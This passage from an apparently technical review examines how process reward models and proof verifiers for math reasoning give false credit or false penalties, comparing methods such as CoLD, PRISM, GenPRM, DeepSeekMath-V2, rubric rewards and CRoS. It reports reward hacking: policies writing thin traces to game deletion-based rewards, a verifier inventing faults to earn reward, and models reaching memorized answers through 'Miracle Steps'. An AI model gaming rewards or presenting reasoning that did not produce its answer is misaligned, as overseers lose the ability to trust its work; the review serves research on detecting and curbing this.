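where r is the PRM's score, B is the estimator's output (between 0 and 1), and ℓ is the step's length in tokens. The constants c and α set the strength of the correction. In words, the method scales the PRM's score by the bias estimate, subtracts a multiple of that estimate, and then subtracts a small charge for every token.

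To make the estimator respond to length rather than reasoning, the researchers garble its input. They shift each token's number in the vocabulary by up to five places, which scrambles the words but keeps the length. Training also rewards the estimator for tracking length and penalizes the PRM for doing so. Without the garbling, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 49.2% to 47.2%.

The formula can be rewritten as B × (r − c) − α × ℓ, so its effect depends on c. Suppose a longer wording raises B from 0.2 to 0.4, ignoring the penalty per token. With c = 1.1, a strong step (r = 0.9) drops from −0.04 to −0.08, and a weak one (r = 0.3) drops from −0.16 to −0.32. Length always lowers the score, and it does so more for weak steps. With c = 0.7, however, the strong step rises from 0.04 to 0.08, so the correction rewards its length. Zheng and colleagues found that 1.1 worked best for solutions by Llama-3-70B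 and 0.7 for those by a smaller model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B.

The corrected PRM chose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B, eight of which were padded copies of the other eight. Average accuracy on two sets of problems rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 to 258. Part of the drop in length comes from the test's design, because choosing an original over its copy shortens the solution without changing the answer. The accuracy gain is more meaningful because it requires choosing a solution with a different answer. The gain was only about one point for the two smaller models tested, but five points on MATH500 for a newer model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

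The penalty per token, α, has to stay small. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced accuracy with Llama's solutions to 53.7%, worse than with no correction. At that setting, ten extra tokens lower the score by a full point, more than the whole range of the PRM's scores, so the selection mostly favors short steps. CoLD can reduce both false credit for padding and false penalties for concise steps. It may also wrongly penalize valid steps that need to be long, such as one that works through several cases, and a test built from padded copies can't measure that.

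### Training on pairs of steps

PRISM, the training method of Agrawal and colleagues, teaches a PRM to rank steps instead of labeling each one separately. Each training example has a right step and a wrong step that follow the same partial solution. With scores r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. If the right step scores 0.85 and a nearly identical wrong one scores 0.80, ordinary training pushes the second score hard towards zero, and may drag down the sound reasoning the two steps share. The pairwise loss just widens the gap.

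Pairing also removes some shortcuts. Both steps follow the same earlier work on the same problem, so a PRM can't distinguish them by the problem's topic or the quality of that work, though it can still use differences in wording.

The human labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Using later steps from a solution as wrong answers for earlier positions brought the total to roughly 220,000. The table shows PRMBench results for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

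| Training | False credit | False penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary loss, with later steps as wrong answers | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, smaller set of pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| PRISM (pairwise loss and later steps) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Most of the reduction in false credit, and most of the increase in false penalties, came with the larger set of pairs. PRISM did more than make the grader stricter on this benchmark. Raising the pass mark would also reduce false credit and increase false penalties, but the paper's curves show a better trade-off with PRISM than with the original PRM across a range of pass marks.

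The use of later steps as wrong answers is still questionable. Agrawal and colleagues justify it with a solution to a quadratic equation, where writing the final root before the simplifications would be true but premature. A strict grader could reasonably object to that. But derivation A, the textbook sum, first counts 50 terms and then finds their average. Neither fact depends on the other, so a solver could state the average first. If they were separate steps, PRISM could still use "the average is 50" as a wrong answer at the start of the solution. The PRM would then learn to penalize a harmless change of order, as well as solutions that reach the result in fewer steps, even if the shortcut is fully justified.

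The gains on PRMBench fit this concern. After the last round of training, the PRM's score for detecting circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0, and its score for detecting redundant steps rose from 49.1 to 53.5. Its score for false statements rose only from 71.7 to 73.8, its score for contradictions hardly changed, and its score for confident false claims fell from 78.5 to 75.6. The PRM seems to have learned more about whether a step belongs at a given point than about whether it is true.

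Results on ProcessBench are even less favorable. After three rounds of training, the PRM located the first error in 58.5% of faulty solutions to olympiad problems, up from 54.6%, but accepted 72.6% of correct solutions, down from 85.5%. (The paper's column headings for these two rates appear to be swapped, but according to its text, acceptance fell.) The combined score dropped from 66.7 to 64.8. On grade-school problems, acceptance fell much less, from 96.4% to 93.8%.

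PRISM also discards some of the pairs that would be most useful against a preference for style. Training moves from pairs with a large score gap to pairs with a small one, and leaves out every pair in which the wrong step already scores higher, because the researchers consider such pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. This excludes any pair in which the PRM scores a polished error above a clumsy valid step.

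In reinforcement learning, replacing Qwen's original PRM with the PRISM version raised a small policy's accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on grade-school problems and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH500, but lowered it slightly on two other sets. The comparison doesn't include the policy's accuracy before training, so it shows that PRISM was the better reward overall but not that either PRM improved the policy.

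### Flagging suspicious scores

*EST-PRM* tests three simpler defenses on Math-Shepherd. They flag traces whose scores look inflated and leave the PRM unchanged.

| Defense | Padded traces flagged | Reordered traces flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lower of the PRM's score and a general model's verdict | 19% | 34% | 5–6% |
| Subtract 0.02 per step | 13% | 22% | 4–5% |
| Compare the score with those of ordinary traces | 0% | 0% | 1% |

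Detection rates are low, partly because of how the flags work. The first defense scores each trace with both the PRM and a general model, whose verdict is 0 or 1, and flags the trace when the lower score is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the unedited trace. This can happen only if the PRM's own score rose by more than 10%, which it did for 22.4% of padded traces and 32.8% of reordered ones, and the defense flagged most of these. The general model adds nothing to detection, because a verdict of 0 makes the lower score zero and prevents a flag. That zero would prevent false credit if a developer used the lower score as the reward, but the detection rate doesn't measure this benefit.

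A low detection rate can mean that the step penalty is working. If the penalty cancels the gain from padding, the corrected score no longer rises and there is nothing to flag.

The third defense could hardly have worked, because its formula flags a trace only when the score is unusually low, and the edits of concern raise scores. The paper instead attributes the failure to edited traces staying within the usual range of scores.

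Both defenses that flagged anything compare an edited trace with the original. The original is available in an experiment, but a policy in training writes only the padded version. The adjusted scores would so be more useful than the flags for actual training, and the experiment would have to measure how well those scores separate right traces from wrong ones.

### Writing out a check before scoring

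A grader that writes an analysis before its verdict can redo the algebra as it writes, while a PRM that outputs only a number has to do so in a single pass. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such a grader for individual steps. For each step it writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, reads the output, and then answers yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" is the step's score.

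On ProcessBench, the full 7-billion-parameter grader scored 75.2 with one written check and 80.5 when it averaged eight checks. A version trained on the same 23,000 examples to answer yes or no directly scored 60.0. Most of the gain came from finding more of the wrong steps, so the written check mainly reduces false credit.

With eight checks per step, the fully trained grader scored 79.3 using only its written analysis and 80.5 when it also ran code. A version trained only on code scored 69.6. Running code may have added little because many errors in proofs and olympiad solutions, such as a missing case, don't show up in a calculation.

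The training labels could make this kind of grader hostile to unusual steps. They depend on how a step changes a completer's chance of reaching the right answer:

progress = chance after the step / chance before it

A step counts as right if the completer's success rate after the step, divided by its success rate before it, is at least 0.8. Suppose the completer succeeds 80% of the time before a valid but unfamiliar step, and 50% of the time after it because it is worse at continuing from such steps. The ratio is 0.625, so the step is labeled wrong. The usual hard label would mark it right, since some completions still succeed. Zhao and colleagues discard any solution where these labels conflict with a judge model's, which is about 51% of candidates. This should remove many of the bad labels, but it also removes the unusual solutions from the training data.

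GenPRM rejected nearly half of the correct steps on PRMBench, which is a reason for concern. Its good ProcessBench score suggests that it isn't this strict on all material, but a developer would want to know which correct steps it rejects.

DeepSeekMath-V2 applies written checks to whole proofs, without a reference solution. Its verifier lists the faults it finds and then gives a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its training reward was initially 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is an expert's score, as long as its answer had the required layout. Shao and colleagues noticed that the verifier could receive full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while citing a fault that did not exist.

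This matters for unconventional proofs because a verifier that has learned to invent faults can invent them in valid work too. The researchers therefore trained a second grader to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this grader's assessment, so an accurate score with invented reasons was no longer rewarded. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader supplied both the reward and the quality figure, so some increase was expected even if the faults had not become more genuine.

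The same approach later replaced human labels. The verifier analyzes a new proof many times, and the second grader reviews each reported fault. If the second grader confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets full marks. In principle this is fair to unusual proofs, because the verifier has to identify a specific error that another check confirms. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments but don't give an agreement rate.

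Repeated checking can still reject valid proofs. In its most intensive search, the system keeps revising a proof until it passes all 64 checks or reaches 16 rounds. If each check wrongly faulted a valid proof 2% of the time, independently of the others, only 27% of valid proofs would pass all 64. The rest would be revised unnecessarily, perhaps towards a more conventional argument.

Experts reviewed the highest-scoring proofs for 24 competition problems and judged 20 fully solved, including 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam. All 20 proofs had passed every check. This is good evidence that the system can recognize sound proofs when it uses enough computation, but it doesn't show how many other sound proofs the verifier rejected.

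The proof writer also learned to assess its own work. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to how accurate and well-founded its self-assessment was. A worthless proof could therefore earn 0.24 if the writer rated it as worthless, but nothing if the writer rated it as perfect.

### Checking steps in a proof assistant

Running code tests a calculation regardless of how the surrounding prose is written. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that extends this to logical arguments. It accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every inference follows from its rules. Derivations A and B both pass once they are written in that language, although one uses the textbook formula and the other cancels squares.

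The difficulty is then in translating the prose faithfully. A faithful translation of derivation C would include the false claim that there are 49 odd numbers from 1 to 99, and the checker would reject it. But a language model doing the translation might silently correct 49 to 50. The checker would then accept the corrected proof, and C would get credit for a proof it doesn't contain.

Derivation D's only written claim, that 4950/2 + 25 = 2500, is correct arithmetic but has no stated connection to the odd numbers. An automated prover could easily add the missing step by computing their sum directly, but that would show that D's answer is true without showing that D justified it. Whether D should pass depends on how much the system may fill in, so the old disagreement about omitted reasons remains.

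Translation can also fail altogether, and a grader that counts a failed translation as a reasoning error will penalize valid steps that are hard to formalize. If 90% of steps translate and failures are independent, only about 35% of ten-step solutions will translate in full. Failures would probably be more common for informal geometric arguments or unfamiliar concepts than for routine algebra. To evaluate such a grader, researchers would have to measure both the share of steps it can translate and the share of those translations that keep the original meaning.

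### Right answers reached by unsound jumps

Formal checkers and written verifiers are both meant to catch solutions that reach the right answer without a sound argument. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on final answers. Four annotators sorted the flaws in these solutions into six types.

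| Flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Using an operation without checking that it is allowed | 34 |
| Reaching the right number by coincidence | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few examples | 21 |
| Miracle Steps: jumping to a correct result without a derivation | 21 |
| Assuming something unproved that happens to hold | 18 |
| Making an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Miracle Steps are the most suspicious flaw because the answer may not come from the written reasoning. To test this, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of problems with other flaws. The researchers suggest that the model had memorized many of the answers. This is plausible, but there were only 21 Miracle Steps, so the difference amounts to about four cases, and 64 guesses can include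 the right answer even if the model hasn't memorized it.

Stronger models showed similar flaws on 32 questions chosen because the small model's correct answers to them all rested on faulty reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would be much lower on ordinary problems.

The proposed remedy is a reward model that scores the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem, penalizing flaws like those in the table instead of checking only the answer. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with outcome rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards. The gap between this share and the share with at least one correct answer narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points. These figures imply that the share with a correct answer rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, and that the fraction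 of those problems with a sound solution rose from 46% to 75%. Miracle Steps became 71% less common.

This is strong evidence that rewards for reasoning can reduce false credit, but they may also wrongly penalize valid jumps. The definition of a Miracle Step includes reasoning that annotators find disconnected or incomprehensible, and an expert's shortcut can look that way to someone who doesn't know it. Derivation D might well count as a Miracle Step. The annotators also discarded four problems that were beyond their abilities or whose solutions they were unsure of, which is sensible for building a taxonomy but removes some of the hardest cases for a grader.

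One of the paper's examples is debatable. After two failed attempts at finding a pair of functions, the model tries f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is correct. Mang and colleagues mark this guess as a Miracle Step, but guessing a candidate is a normal way to start on such a problem. The clearer failure is that the model then checks only n = 1 and never properly shows that no other pair works. Penalizing the guess would discourage a useful method, so a rubric could instead require a proper check.

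### Rewarding steps that the answer depends on

Another way to discourage memorized answers is to reward traces that the answer depends on. Early versions of this idea had poor results. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model with several of them, always alongside a reward for correct answers.

Two of these rewards delete part of the trace and measure how much the answer, or its probability, changes. A policy can raise such a reward by writing a trace that barely supports the answer, so that the answer changes easily whichever part is deleted. The policies trained on these rewards did something like this. Their traces averaged 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for a policy trained on outcomes alone, and fewer than a third of the traces explicitly derived the answer.

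A third reward is higher when inserting mistakes into the trace changes the answer. A policy that corrects the mistakes scores badly, so training discouraged self-correction. The share of traces with words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%, and on a number puzzle the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. All three rewards measured a real dependence of the answer on the trace, but the policies learned to increase it without reasoning better.

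CRoS changes only the order of the lines. It compares the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the original trace with the same quantity after two scrambled versions:

F = L(original) − average L(scrambled)

A frozen copy of the starting model supplies the probabilities. Among the correct solutions in a group, those with a higher F get a bonus and those with a lower F get a deduction. Incorrect solutions get neither. The policy can't benefit from leaving out information or refusing to correct errors, because every line is still there.

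On five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, the policy's accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% for outcome rewards and 43.8% for the best earlier reward. On new puzzles of the two kinds used in training, it only matched outcome rewards, at 34.5%. Another model also judged its traces to be better. When a hint in the question changed the answer, the trace acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, up from 18.8% with outcome rewards. However, the policy also followed such hints more often and declined fewer unanswerable questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on a trace is more likely to accept whatever the trace contains.

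CRoS doesn't check whether any step is valid. It would reward an unsound argument that reaches the right answer if scrambling its lines made the answer less likely. It also favors arguments whose order matters. A proof that treats five independent cases can be as sound as a chain of five dependent steps, but scrambling it reduces the answer's likelihood less, so it would tend to rank lower. CRoS would not score Derivation B if it were written in three lines, because the method excludes traces with fewer than four.

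The position of the answer can also distort tests based on altered traces. When the researchers inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points, the CRoS score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, and the reward that inserts mistakes ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The CRoS score varied less in absolute terms but more in relative terms (a factor of 1.7 against 1.5). Training uses only the ranking of the scores, so the small absolute size of the CRoS scores does little to protect against this distortion.

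### Tests on valid but unconventional work

Most of these repairs target false credit, and their tests differ in how much they reveal about sound reasoning in an unfamiliar form.

| Repair | Closest evidence on valid, unusual work |
|---|---|
| CoLD | Selection among solutions and their padded copies |
| PRISM | Score on alternative correct solutions, which fell from 99.7 to 98.7 |
| *EST-PRM*'s flags | False alarms on ordinary traces, 1% to 6% |
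| GenPRM | Acceptance of correct PRMBench steps, 52.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert review of its highest-scoring proofs |
| Rubric rewards | Share of AIME problems with a sound solution |
| CRoS | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle |

PRISM has the most direct evidence, and its score on PRMBench's alternative solutions drops by only one point. But those solutions present their steps in the order their writer chose, so they don't test the shortcuts and reorderings that PRISM's training treats as wrong. It is more worrying that the retrained PRM accepts fewer olympiad solutions on ProcessBench. Agrawal and colleagues could learn a good deal by counting how many of the correct solutions that only the retrained PRM rejects take an uncommon route.
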